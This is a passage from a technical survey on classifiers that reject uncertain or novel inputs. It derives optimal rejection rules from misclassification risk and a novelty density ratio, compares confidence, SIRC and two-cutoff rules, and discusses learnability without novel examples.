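∫ p a [(1 − w) r/t + w g] dx.

Multiplying by t/(1 − w) shows that the best rejector uses the score

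r(x) + (w t/(1 − w)) g(x).

The multiple of g(x) now has an explicit formula, so the designer does not have to search for it. The formula contains t because selective risk divides the errors by the known acceptance rate. The lower the floor, the more each error adds to the selective risk, and the less relative weight novelty gets. When w = 1, the score is g(x) alone.

Once the score is known, an engineer only has to choose the threshold. They can do this by scoring a sample of known inputs and picking the value that accepts a fraction t of them. There is only one limit to meet, so a single acceptance probability is enough for all inputs whose score equals the threshold.

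The weight does not give the same control as a ceiling. For the four cells with t = 0.8, a weight of 0.5 makes the multiple 0.8, and the system accepts cells 1 and 2, which lets in 15% of novel inputs. A weight of 0.1 makes the multiple 0.089, and the system accepts cells 1 and 3 and half of cell 2, which lets in 35%. At the weight where the system switches between these solutions, about 0.19, every mixture of the two is equally good, including the one that lets in 20%. No weight makes that mixture the only best solution, so a designer with a firm ceiling should use the 2023 version.

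As Franc and colleagues stress, this rule does not depend on π, and neither does the 2023 version with a floor and a ceiling. Both rules still depend, through g(x), on what the novel inputs look like.

But a rule that ignores π can be a poor choice at some values of π. The optimal rule for the four cells is also the cost-based rule with c_k = 0.3625 and c_n − c_0 = μ(1 − π)/π. That difference rises from 0.75 at π = 0.2 to 18.6 at π = 0.01, where the same limits make sense only if labelling a novel input is far worse than mislabelling a known one. Converting limits into costs is a good way to check whether the limits are reasonable, even if the designer could not have specified the costs in advance.

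### A cap on total rejections

A clinic's doctors have a fixed number of hours, and a rejected case uses them up whether the disease is listed or not. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore limit the share of all inputs that the system rejects, which they consider a more intuitive quantity for a practitioner to control. Their objective is

(1 − w) ∫ p r a dx + w ∫ q a dx,

and the budget b requires that

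(1 − π) ∫ p (1 − a) dx + π ∫ q (1 − a) dx ≤ b.

The first integral is the share of all known inputs that the system accepts and mislabels, so it is not divided by the known acceptance rate. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the budget, collecting the terms that contain a(x) gives the rule:

reject when (1 − w) r(x) + (w − λπ) g(x) > λ(1 − π).

Here λ is the penalty for each rejection, and it rises as the budget gets tighter. The rule under this budget depends on π, unlike the rule under a floor on known acceptance. The multiple of g(x) also has no explicit formula, because λ has to be found first.

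An appendix to the paper swaps the labels of the two multipliers. In this notation, the weight on accepted novel inputs is w − λπ and the weight on rejected known inputs is λ(1 − π). The main text calls these c_out and c_in respectively, but the appendix labels w − λπ as c_in and λ(1 − π) as c_out. With w = 0.5, π = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the correct novelty weight is 0.44 and the correct threshold is 0.24. Using the appendix's labels in the main rule would swap these two values.

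The formula also gives g(x) a negative weight when λ exceeds w/π, so, oddly, an input that looks more novel is less likely to be rejected.

This happens because the objective depends on error rates, while the budget limits the number of inputs rejected. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are novel, w is 0.5, and the budget allows ten rejections. Rejecting ten novel inputs lowers the novel acceptance rate by 10/900, which improves the objective by 0.0056. Rejecting ten known inputs with r(x) = 0.3 prevents only three errors on average, but this lowers the error rate on the 100 known inputs by 3/100, which improves the objective by 0.015. Rejecting the known inputs therefore improves the objective more, even though it prevents seven fewer wrong labels on average.

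With these values, a scarce budget goes first to known inputs with r(x) above 0.111. In general the cutoff is

w(1 − π) / ((1 − w)π),

and it is below 1 only if π exceeds w. In the paper's main experiments w is 0.75 and half the test inputs are novel, so the problem doesn't arise.

The four cells show how badly the rule can go wrong. At π = 0.9 and w = 0.5, cell 2 contains 12% of all inputs, and three quarters of them are novel. Cell 4 contains 54.5% of inputs, and 99% of them are novel. If at most 12% of inputs can be rejected, the optimal rule rejects all of cell 2 and accepts all of cell 4. Out of 1,000 inputs, those 120 rejections prevent about 99 wrong labels, whereas rejecting 120 inputs from cell 4 instead would prevent 119.

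A designer who cares about the number of wrong labels can avoid this by setting w = π. The rule then becomes

r(x) + (1 − λ) o(x) > λ,

which is Chow's rule applied to the whole deployment population, with λ in place of the rejection cost. The novelty weight is never negative, because λ can't usefully exceed 1 when a rejection prevents at most one wrong label. The drawback is that the designer must know π, which the budget already required.

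### Separate limits for two known classes

Selective risk pools all the known classes, so it can be low even when the error rate for a rare class is high. For example, a system that labels 1,000 known cases and makes 20 mistakes has a selective risk of 2%. If 20 of those cases are melanomas and ten of the mistakes are on them, the system has mislabelled half of the melanomas it accepted.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, consider two known classes and a classifier that may decline to choose between them. They set a separate limit for each class on the share of wrong labels among the members that the classifier labels. They aim to leave as few inputs unlabelled as possible while meeting both limits.

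The best rule uses the ratio of the two classes' densities at x. It assigns one class when the ratio is above an upper threshold, the other when the ratio is below a lower threshold, and declines in between. As in the four-cell example, the rule may have to choose at random for inputs exactly on a threshold.

This problem does not include novel inputs. The ratio compares one known class with the other, whereas g(x) compares novel inputs with all known ones. If a photograph of an unlisted disease looked much more like eczema than psoriasis, the rule would label it eczema rather than rejecting it, and the mistake would not count towards either limit.

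The paper adds a way to make limits hold beyond the sample used to set them. The procedure fits a score on one part of the data and tests pairs of thresholds on a separate labelled part. A pair passes only if its errors in both classes are convincingly below the limits, and the final rule labels every input that any passing pair would label. Rava and Gang prove that this rule meets both limits with a probability chosen by the user, however poor the score is. The guarantee still holds if the proportions of the two classes change, provided that inputs within each class keep the same distribution.

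Their simulations show why the margin is needed. In one set, two normally distributed classes lie between 1.5 and 3.5 standard deviations apart, both limits are 10%, and the calibration sample has 500 examples per class. A method by Ndaoud and colleagues that only requires the measured error rates to meet the limits exceeded at least one true limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, depending on the distance. Rava and Gang's procedure did so in at most 0.5% of runs.

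The safety margin leaves many extra inputs unlabelled when the classes overlap. When the classes were two standard deviations apart, the procedure left 42.2% of inputs unlabelled on average, while the best rule with known distributions would leave 19.4%. At three standard deviations, the procedure left 1.7%.

The same danger should apply when a rejector is tuned to meet a floor and a ceiling on a validation sample, since one that only just meets both limits there can easily miss one on new inputs. A margin can protect the floor, because known inputs are available for testing. Protecting the ceiling the same way would require a sample of the novel inputs that will actually arrive.

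## Is classifier confidence or a novelty score enough alone?

The optimal rule needs both r(x) and g(x), but many rejectors use a single number, usually the softmax confidence. A network's softmax layer turns raw scores (logits) into class probabilities that add up to 1, and the softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used low confidence as a sign of both misclassification and novel inputs, and researchers still compare new methods with this baseline.

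### What confidence leaves out

Softmax probabilities, like r(x), are conditional on the input being known. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes that condition into the formula itself. Let P(y | x) be the probability of known class y among all deployment inputs that look like x, and let n(x) again be the probability that such an input is novel. An input can only belong to class y if it is known, so P(y | x) = (1 − n(x)) P_known(y | x), and therefore

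P_known(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − n(x)).

The division scales the known classes up until their probabilities add up to 1, however small their total was before.

Suppose ten known classes are equally likely at x. If n(x) is 1%, each class has an overall probability of 0.099, and dividing by 0.99 gives a confidence of 0.1. If n(x) is 99%, each has an overall probability of 0.001, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.1 again. A confidence threshold must accept both inputs or reject both, although the first is almost certainly from a known class and the second almost certainly from a novel one. Better calibration would not help, because the confidence of 0.1 is already exact in both cases.

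Confidence can even be highest where nearly every input is novel. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate this with two known classes on a line and novel inputs spread evenly along it. Suppose the classes are equally common and normally distributed around −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the novel inputs range from −10 to 10. At x = 0 the confidence is 0.5 and g(x) is about 0.2. At x = 6 the confidence is above 0.9999 and g(x) is about 67,000. A confidence threshold rejects the inputs around 0 first, which mostly belong to the known classes unless novel inputs are very common.

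Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the largest logit and the gap between the two largest probabilities can also fail. Neither contains any information about q.

### The open-set case

In open-set classification, the novel inputs come from classes missing from the training set, and the known classes look the same in training and deployment. This seems a favourable setting for confidence. With one missing class and no cost for label errors, the optimal rule is, as before, a threshold on n(x). In Lemma 3.2 of Narasimhan and colleagues, that threshold is

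t = c_in π / (c_in π + c_out (1 − π)).

The lemma then restates the rule in terms of confidence: reject when

max P_known(y | x) ≥ max P(y | x) / (1 − t),

where both maxima are over the known classes. The paper concludes that the optimal rule rejects when confidence is *higher* than a threshold, and calls this the precise opposite of the usual practice.

That remark is misleading because the threshold on the right changes with x. It equals the confidence multiplied by (1 − n(x))/(1 − t), by the identity above. Confidence therefore appears on both sides and cancels, leaving n(x) ≥ t.

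When t = 0.5, an input with confidence 0.95 and n(x) = 0.1 has a threshold of 0.95 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.71, so the rule accepts it. An input with confidence 0.4 and n(x) = 0.8 has a threshold of 0.16, so the rule rejects it. The optimal rule accepts the more confident input, as a confidence threshold would. High confidence alone is not a reason to reject. Once n(x) is known, confidence doesn't affect this particular decision.

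For some distributions the order is reversed. In one of the paper's figures, three known classes and a missing one all have round normal distributions in a plane, and the novel inputs get clearly higher confidence than the known ones. The result depends on where the missing class lies. If it lay midway between two known classes, its members would tend to get low confidence.

The paper's worked example gives the threshold on n(x) as c_in/(c_in + c_out), which is correct only when novel and known inputs are equally common. With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.8, this formula gives 0.2 whatever the value of π. At π = 0.1 the correct threshold is about 0.027, so an engineer who used 0.2 would accept many inputs that the rule should reject.

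Lemma 3.4 states that for any confidence threshold there are class probabilities for which it disagrees with the optimal rule. The printed proof swaps "accept" and "reject" in both of its cases. With ten equally likely known classes, the correct version is:

- A threshold of 0.1 or less accepts every input, including those that are almost certainly novel.
- A threshold above 0.1 rejects every input, including those that are almost certainly known.

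Another problem with the proof is that it gives n(x) the same value everywhere. That value is then π, so t changes with it. The density ratio is 1 at every x, and whether to reject depends only on which of c_in and c_out is larger.

Letting n(x) vary fixes the argument. Suppose n(x) is 0.99 for half of all inputs and 0.01 for the other half, so π = 0.5, and the two weights are equal, so t = 0.5. The optimal rule accepts the second half, which contains 99% of the known inputs and 1% of the novel ones. A confidence threshold can only accept everything or nothing. This one example shows that no confidence threshold is optimal, whereas the printed proof needs a different distribution for each case.

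### Typical inputs with uncertain labels

The density ratio has the opposite weakness, which is why the Neyman-Pearson test accepted the blurred photograph of eczema. Suppose novel inputs never look like known ones, so g(x) = 0 for every known input. Suppose also that ten classes are equally likely for half of the known inputs, while the labels of the other half are certain. A density-ratio test cannot separate the two halves, so it accepts both, with a selective risk of 0.45. A rejector that also used r(x) could accept only the second half and make no errors on known inputs. A better novelty detector would not help, because the values of g(x) are already exact.

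In practice, novelty scores often measure how far an input lies from the training data in a network's feature space, which is formed by the values in its last hidden layer. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well such scores find label errors when ImageNet classifiers are given images that are damaged, unusually difficult or drawn in other styles, but still show listed classes. Their measures include the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

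For a vision transformer, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the nearest class average after adjusting for the spread of the features, had 0.423, worse than guessing. The gap was much smaller on another network, ConvNeXt-B, where confidence had 0.853 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.807.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for a ten-class image classifier. Feature distance was worse than confidence at ranking errors, and adding it to confidence and entropy made error detection worse. The most common mistakes were dogs labelled as cats and cats labelled as dogs. Distance may miss these errors because a dog that resembles a cat can still be close to many training images.

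Distance is also an imperfect substitute for g(x), so these experiments are better evidence about common novelty scores than about the ratio itself. Distance can miss novelty too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

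### Why confidence often falls on novel inputs

Confidence detects novel inputs surprisingly well given the proofs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) found that confidence scored between 75% and 99% at this task across a range of datasets and networks, with no obvious mechanism to explain the result. In *Mining the Shadows* (2026), confidence has an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88 for novel inputs on three standard image benchmarks.

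The proofs assume exact class probabilities. Where known inputs are very rare, the training data hardly constrain the network's output, so its confidence depends on how it extrapolates. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. For an ordinary classifier, that constant is the frequency of each class in the training set. With ten equally common classes, confidence would drift towards 0.1, the lowest value possible.

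They trace the drift to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that overlap less with the directions these weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The biases then determine most of the output, and in trained networks they give roughly the class frequencies.

This drift can make a confidence threshold optimal. If the novelty odds never fall as r(x) rises, then r(x) plus a positive multiple of o(x) rises with r(x). A single cutoff on r(x) then gives the same decisions as the full rule, though it must be stricter than the cutoff in Chow's rule when novel inputs are present. A cutoff on a network's reported confidence can also match the full rule if that confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the full score.

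Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Kang and colleagues mostly studied changes that leave the correct label unchanged, such as noise, rotation and drawing style, rather than classes missing from the training data. They found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and say they cannot fully explain when the drift occurs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes another possibility, in which a network continues its last linear trend outside the training data. In a classifier, that can push confidence towards 1, as in the one-dimensional example at x = 6.

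Novel classes can also share features with known ones. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) describe existing open-set methods as detecting novelty by the absence of familiar features. They argue that training also shrinks features that don't help separate the known classes, even when those features would reveal a novel one. Li and colleagues give the example of a dog shown to a classifier of cars and trucks. If the dog has the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently label it a truck.

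### Recent tests of the pattern

A classifier's confidence may fall on novel inputs, but by too little to match its loss of accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. On Living-17, a set of 17 categories of living things, one network's accuracy fell from 89% to 57%, while its mean confidence fell only from 93% to 84%. Kang and colleagues had used the same benchmark as evidence that predictions drift towards the class frequencies. Both findings can hold, because the drift can be much smaller than the loss of accuracy.

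Su and colleagues also damaged familiar images until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the unseen subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17 percentage points on the damaged images and by 10 on the unseen subtypes. The subtypes still had a correct broad label, so they were not strictly novel. Even so, the result suggests that confidence may not fall enough to flag a sharp photograph of an unlisted skin disease, which is unfamiliar but undamaged.

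Li and colleagues found both kinds of confusion on ImageNet. Known images with several valid labels had unusually high uncertainty, and scores based on the network's outputs separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detection of novel photographs of striped textures was no better than guessing. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted an average of more than 60% of novel ones.

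Classifier confidence can work less well outside photography. Siwek, Grzywacz and Linh (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, used an array of gas sensors to identify organisms that attack oak roots, leaving out one of five pathogens at a time. Their classifiers labelled about 99% of known samples correctly, but the network's confidence detected the missing pathogen with an average AUROC of 0.57, while Mahalanobis distance in the same network reached 0.97. For two of the five pathogens, confidence was higher on novel samples than on known ones.

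The order reversed on a second dataset, recorded over three years as the sensors drifted, where confidence scored 0.68 and distance 0.63. With only five pathogens and six gases to compare, none of the tested differences between methods was statistically significant. Still, the reversal is a reason not to choose a score just because it did well on someone else's data.

A better classifier often helps, but not reliably. In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), accuracy on known classes and performance on novel ones correlated at 0.84 to 0.99 across five video datasets. Part of this correlation may arise only because some datasets are easier in both respects. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.551 for confidence on unknown seizure types, using a classifier that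 was only 55% to 74% accurate on known inputs. The classifier's weakness may explain that result, but it cannot explain the gas sensor failure.

A classifier's confidence on novel classes can depend even on the random starting point of training. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) tests five training runs of an animal and vehicle classifier on photographs of house numbers. With the standard training loss, only some runs gave highly confident labels to digits that looked nothing like any of the ten known classes.

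## Can one combined score be optimal?

A single score per input, r(x) plus a multiple of g(x), is enough if the costs or limits are fixed and every rejection leads to the same response. But the right multiple differs between users, so no single ranking of inputs suits them all. A vendor who supplies r(x) and g(x) separately, rather than only the combined score, lets each user choose the multiple.

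### When the ranking reverses

Inputs B and D from the cost example show the difference. B is ambiguous but almost certainly from a known class, with r(x) = 0.25 and novelty odds of 0.011. D is less ambiguous, with r(x) = 0.15, but has higher novelty odds of 0.1. Let w = c_n − c_0 be the extra cost of labelling a novel input instead of rejecting it, so the score is r(x) + w o(x).

| Novelty weight w | Score of B | Score of D | Rejected first |
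|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.25 | B |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.35 | D |

The two scores are equal at w = 1.125. The reversal does no harm if the threshold is 0.2, because the system rejects both inputs at either weight. But with a weight of 2 and a threshold of 0.3, the system should accept B and reject D. A system that still ranked inputs with a weight of 1 could not do that, since any threshold that rejected D would also reject B.

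Two inputs swap places in the rejection order at some positive weight exactly when one has the higher r(x) and the other the higher g(x). This is true of every pair among inputs A to D except A and D, because D is higher on both. As the weight grows from zero, the rejection order changes from B, D, A, C to C, D, A, B.

The order can also change while the costs stay fixed. Raising π from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising w from 1 to 2.25, so D overtakes B.

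Limits on error rates cause similar reversals. In the four-cell example, when the rejector must accept at least 80% of known inputs and at most 15% of novel ones, the best rejector accepts all of cell 2 and none of cell 3. If the limit on novel inputs rises to 35%, the best rejector accepts all of cell 3 and half of cell 2. No fixed ranking of the cells can produce both results.

The exception, mentioned earlier, is when the novelty odds never fall as r(x) rises. Every positive weight then ranks inputs in the same order, so changing the costs only moves the threshold.

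### A test of fixed and free weights

In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues also applied two common measures, AUROC and OSCR, to the rankings in their one-dimensional problem. The table shows these alongside the selective risks at a floor of 70% and a ceiling of 20%. AUROC here measures how well a ranking separates known inputs from novel ones, and OSCR summarises accuracy on the accepted known inputs across different acceptance rates for novel inputs.

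| Score | Selective risk | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) alone | 0.157 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| r(x) + 0.2 g(x) | 0.143 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| r(x) alone | cannot meet the limits | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| r(x) + μ g(x), with μ free | 0.133 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

AUROC and OSCR put the three fixed rankings in opposite orders, so neither is a good guide to the joint problem. The density ratio has the best AUROC, but of the two rankings that meet the limits, it has the higher selective risk.

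The last row is a family of rankings, not a single score that is best at everything. Its AUROC of 0.88 comes from ranking by g(x), and its OSCR of 0.86 comes from ranking by r(x). None of the three fixed rankings achieves both values.

The benefit of a free multiple is clearest when the limits change. Slightly loosening the limit on precision lowered the selective risk of the free rule, but not that of the two fixed rankings that meet the limits. With a fixed ranking, the designer can only move the threshold, and the floor on known acceptance already determines where it should be.

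The best multiple also depends on the floor. With the ceiling at 20%, the free rule has the same selective risk as r(x) alone for known acceptance rates up to 58%. The ceiling does not constrain the rule in that range, so novelty needs no weight.

However, the published figures don't match the distributions printed in the paper. Under those distributions, r(x) is about 0.09 for novel inputs and averages 0.20 for known inputs. A ranking by r(x) would therefore accept most novel inputs early, and its AUROC would be below 0.4 rather than 0.76. Recalculating from the printed distributions gives selective risks of about 0.24 for g(x) alone and 0.19 for the best multiple, while r(x) alone reaches a known acceptance rate of only 24%. Choosing the multiple freely still gives the best result, so the comparison supports the theory even though the published figures are unreliable.

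### Ranking by the probability of error

*Know When to Abstain* groups all wrong predictions together, whatever their cause, and applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to separate them from correct ones. The best test then uses the likelihood ratio between the two groups.

This ratio is a function of r(x) and o(x). Correct predictions at x arrive with density (1 − π) p(x) (1 − r(x)). Wrong ones arrive with density (1 − π) p(x) r(x) + π q(x), because every label on a novel input is wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the odds that the label is wrong:

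(r(x) + o(x)) / (1 − r(x)).

The likelihood ratio of wrong to correct predictions is a constant multiple of these odds, so it ranks inputs by their probability of error. This probability is 0.258 for B and 0.227 for D.

If all wrong labels are equally harmful and the only limit is on the share of inputs accepted, ranking inputs by their probability of error is optimal whatever that share is. Any other rejector could lower its error rate by swapping an accepted input for a rejected one with a lower probability of error. So the same ranking works for users who differ only in how much they want to reject.

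In this ranking, the multiple of o(x) is 1 minus the threshold, as in the cost-based rule that penalizes every wrong label equally, so it gets smaller as the threshold rises. Each threshold still gives a straight line in the plane of r(x) and o(x), but the lines have different slopes.

The ranking stops being optimal when any of its conditions fails:

- **Unequal costs.** If labelling a novel input is twice as harmful as mislabelling a known one, the expected harm is 0.269 for B and 0.318 for D. D should then go first.
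- **Separate limits.** In the four-cell example with π = 0.2, the ranking accepts cell 1, then cell 3, then cell 2. By the time it has accepted 80% of known inputs, it has also accepted 35% of novel ones, well above the 20% ceiling.

The likelihood ratio also depends on π. At π = 0.2, the probability of error is 0.268 for B and 0.306 for D, which reverses their order. A single ratio is optimal at every total acceptance rate, but only for a given mixture of known and novel inputs.

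The paper proves that softmax confidence is an optimal score if it equals the probability that the label is correct. When novel inputs are present, this condition is much stronger than calibration on known inputs. A network calibrated on known inputs would give input C a confidence of 0.98, but the label is correct only 33% of the time.

The two new scores in *Know When to Abstain* have a related gap. They compare an input's distance from training examples that the classifier labelled correctly with its distance from those it mislabelled. The mislabelled examples all belong to known classes, so they do not represent all the mistakes that the theory covers. A novel input gets a bad score only if it lies relatively close to the mislabelled examples. This may happen often, since the new scores did better than confidence on four collections of novel images, but the optimality proof does not guarantee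 it.

### Adding, multiplying or using two cutoffs

Rejectors that have both kinds of information can combine them in several ways. The differences are easiest to see on the plot of r(x) against g(x), where the optimal rule accepts every point below a straight line.

Xia and Bouganis proposed a multiplicative rule called Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It uses the softmax confidence S₁ and a second score S₂ that tends to be lower for novel inputs, and rejects when

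(1 − S₁)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))) > t.

The parameter a marks where S₂ becomes suspicious, and b controls how sharply the rule responds. With exact information, S₁ = 1 − r(x) and S₂ could be −g(x). Writing k for −a, the boundary becomes

r = t / (1 + exp(b(g − k))).

This curve is nearly flat when g(x) is well below k, so the decision there depends almost entirely on r(x). The curve drops towards zero as g(x) passes k.

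*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate cutoffs. Its rule first checks whether the input seems known, then whether the predicted label seems reliable, and accepts only inputs that pass both checks. The accepted region is a rectangle on the plot of the two scores.

A rule with two cutoffs can also be written as a rule with one score. If the cutoffs are t_r and t_g, the rule rejects when the larger of r(x)/t_r and g(x)/t_g exceeds 1. All three rules therefore reduce each input to a single number, and they differ in whether they add, multiply or take a maximum.

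Only addition is optimal in general when r(x) and g(x) are exact. Take a SIRC boundary with t = 0.3, b = 1 and k = 5, and consider known inputs close to three points on it:

| Point on the boundary | g(x) | r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.298 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.264 |
| Right | 6 | 0.081 |

Suppose the rejector stops accepting 200 known inputs near the middle point and accepts 100 more near each of the other two. The number of accepted known inputs stays the same, and the novel acceptance rate does too, because the average g(x) is 3 in both groups. But the expected number of label errors falls from 53 to 38. This kind of exchange is possible whenever three boundary points with inputs around them do not lie on a straight line.

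SIRC's score is also zero whenever r(x) is zero, however large g(x) is, so the rule accepts such an input at any positive threshold. Suppose one listed disease is never confused with the others on the list, but an unlisted disease looks just like it. SIRC would accept inputs that look like this disease even if nearly all of them were novel. Narasimhan and colleagues observed more generally that the optimal rule does not have SIRC's form.

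Two cutoffs lead to poor decisions near the corner of the rectangle, as they did with input D. With cutoffs of 0.3 on r(x) and 6 on g(x), the rule accepts an input at r = 0.29 and g = 5.9 but rejects one at r = 0 and g = 6.1. Accepting the second instead of the first would prevent 29 errors per 100 known inputs and barely change the number of novel inputs accepted.

A sum may not be optimal either, because the scale of each term affects the ranking. Replacing o(x) with its square root doesn't change the ranking by novelty, but at a weight of 1 it changes the sum with r(x) to 0.355 for B and 0.466 for D, which reverses their order. *Know When to Abstain* also recommends adding two scores, one based on distances and one on the gap between the two largest logits. It suggests choosing the weight so that neither score dominates, whereas in the optimal rule the costs or limits determine the weight.

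### Why the other shapes can still work

Real novelty scores are rarely estimates of g(x). Xia and Bouganis used the size of a network's feature values, or how far the features fall outside the directions in which training examples mostly vary. They assumed that such a score helps detect novel inputs but doesn't help identify which known inputs the classifier gets wrong. Small differences in the score among ordinary known inputs are then mostly noise, and adding them to the confidence makes it worse at detecting misclassifications. In SIRC, the novelty score S₂ has little effect until it is unusually low. By default, a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of known inputs, and b is one divided by the standard deviation.

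They also considered multiplying the two scores directly. Adding a constant to S₂ would change how that product ranks inputs, even though the constant carries no information. SIRC avoids this because its parameter *a* shifts with the average of S₂.

A curved boundary can even be the right one when the axes show real scores instead of r(x) and g(x). In fact, SIRC's formula is exactly the optimal rule under these assumptions:

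- The rejector sees only S₁ and S₂. The confidence S₁ is calibrated on known inputs, and S₂ adds no information about label errors.
- S₁ and S₂ are independent among known inputs, and also among novel ones.
- Novel inputs receive the same range of confidence values, in the same proportions, as misclassified known inputs.
- S₂ has a normal distribution in both groups, with the same spread but a lower average for novel inputs.

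Let R be the classifier's average error rate on known inputs. The third assumption makes the density ratio for confidence equal to r/R, since inputs with twice the conditional risk are twice as common among the errors. The fourth makes the density ratio for S₂ an exponential, exp(−b(S₂ − a₀)), for some constants b and a₀. By independence, g is the product of the two, so the optimal score is

r + μg = r [1 + (μ/R) exp(−b(S₂ − a₀))].

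Absorbing μ/R into the constant a₀ turns this into SIRC's score. Multiplying makes sense because a confident label is evidence that the input is known. Multiplying works badly for novel inputs that get confident labels, such as the sharp photograph.

The derivation also shows that a should depend on the costs, because its formula contains μ, but SIRC's default a doesn't depend on them. If the two averages of S₂ are one standard deviation apart, the default a corresponds to a μ of about 0.08R. For a classifier with an error rate of 20%, this μ is 0.016, compared with 0.11 for the costs used with inputs A to D. SIRC's default settings would therefore give novelty far too little weight for those costs.

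Experiments fit this account fairly well. Franc and colleagues (2024) estimated g(x) for ImageNet using labelled examples of the novel images, which a designer would not normally have. With both rules tuned on the test data, the straight boundary beat SIRC on four of five novel datasets and did slightly worse on the fifth. Results were mixed with ordinary novelty scores. The best SIRC combination they list beat the best linear one on two of the five datasets, both made up of novel classes that are hard to tell from the known ones.

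Two cutoffs have a practical advantage because they depend only on how each score ranks the inputs. A designer can measure feature distance in any unit, or take its logarithm, and get the same set of possible rules. A sum requires both terms to be on meaningful scales, and a few greatly overestimated density ratios can distort the fitted weight. The shape of the boundary also matters less when the novelty score separates the groups well. If almost no inputs lie near the corner of the rectangle, accepting them by mistake has little effect on overall performance.

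Li, Sha and colleagues report that two cutoffs consistently do better than one, but in their main comparison they choose the best pair of cutoffs on the test data. A pair chosen this way can never do worse than a single cutoff, because it can match the single cutoff by making the other too loose to have any effect. The measured gains are therefore an upper limit on what a designer could expect in practice.

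They also ran a fairer test, using different kinds of novel images to choose the cutoffs and to test them. They trained the classifier on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection, chose the cutoffs using novel images from the related CIFAR-10 collection, and used handwritten digits as the novel images in the test. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high when most accepted inputs have correct labels and most known inputs are accepted with correct labels.

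| Rule | F1, cutoffs from tuning data | F1, best cutoffs for test data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Novelty score alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both cutoffs | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second cutoff still improved on the better single score, but by only 1.1 points. The two-cutoff rule lost 5.9 points when its cutoffs were chosen for the wrong kind of novel image.

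## Can the rule be learned without examples of novel inputs?

In general, the rule cannot be learned without examples of novel inputs. Labelled known inputs are enough to estimate r(x) and p(x), the denominator of the density ratio, but they contain no information about the numerator, q(x). A designer must get q(x) from an assumption or from other data.

### An impossibility theorem

A problem is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some algorithm comes close to the best solution once it has enough examples. The user chooses how close it must come and what chance of failure to allow. The number of examples needed may depend on those two choices, but not on the unknown distributions.

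Franc and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to the problem that sets a minimum acceptance rate for known inputs and a weight on accepting novel ones. The learner is trained only on labelled known inputs and must succeed for every known distribution, every novel distribution and every π. Franc and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that no class of systems containing two different rejectors is learnable in this sense.

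Two imaginary clinics show why. In both, half of the known photographs show arms and half show legs, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. The unlisted disease appears only on arms in the first clinic and only on legs in the second. The designer wants to accept at least half of the known photographs. The best rejector accepts only legs in the first clinic and only arms in the second. Each rejector accepts half of the known photographs and no novel inputs.

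But the training data are the same in both clinics, so the learner has no basis for choosing different rejectors. If its rejector accepts a fraction a of arm photographs and b of leg photographs, the floor requires a + b to be at least 1. The rejector accepts the same fractions of novel inputs, a in the arm clinic and b in the leg clinic, so in at least one clinic it accepts at least half of them, however many training photographs the learner has.

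The published proof is less direct. Franc and colleagues argue that a learner for their problem would also solve a cost-based problem that Fang, Li and colleagues had already proved unlearnable in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

The wording of Theorem 3 needs care. The paper's definition compares the learner with the best system of any kind. By that standard, even a class with one rejector is unlearnable, although a footnote treats such classes as learnable. If the learner is instead compared with the best member of the class, the theorem has exceptions. For example, suppose a class has two rejectors that share a classifier, where one accepts every input and the other accepts each input with probability 0.5. The second is better if the floor is 0.5 or lower, and otherwise only the first meets the floor. The learner can therefore choose between them without any data.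 Such exceptions have little practical use.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves a simpler theorem: for any detector and any fixed known distribution, some novel distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. This holds because novel inputs might look exactly like known ones. In that case even the optimal rule could not separate them, so the theorem doesn't show how much the lack of novel examples hurts performance. In the two-clinics example, by contrast, a rejector with the right information would make no mistakes.

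### An unknown share of novel inputs

Fang and colleagues count errors over the whole deployment population, so their best rule can depend on π. A learner that sees only known inputs has to produce its rule without knowing π. The error rate of any fixed rule is

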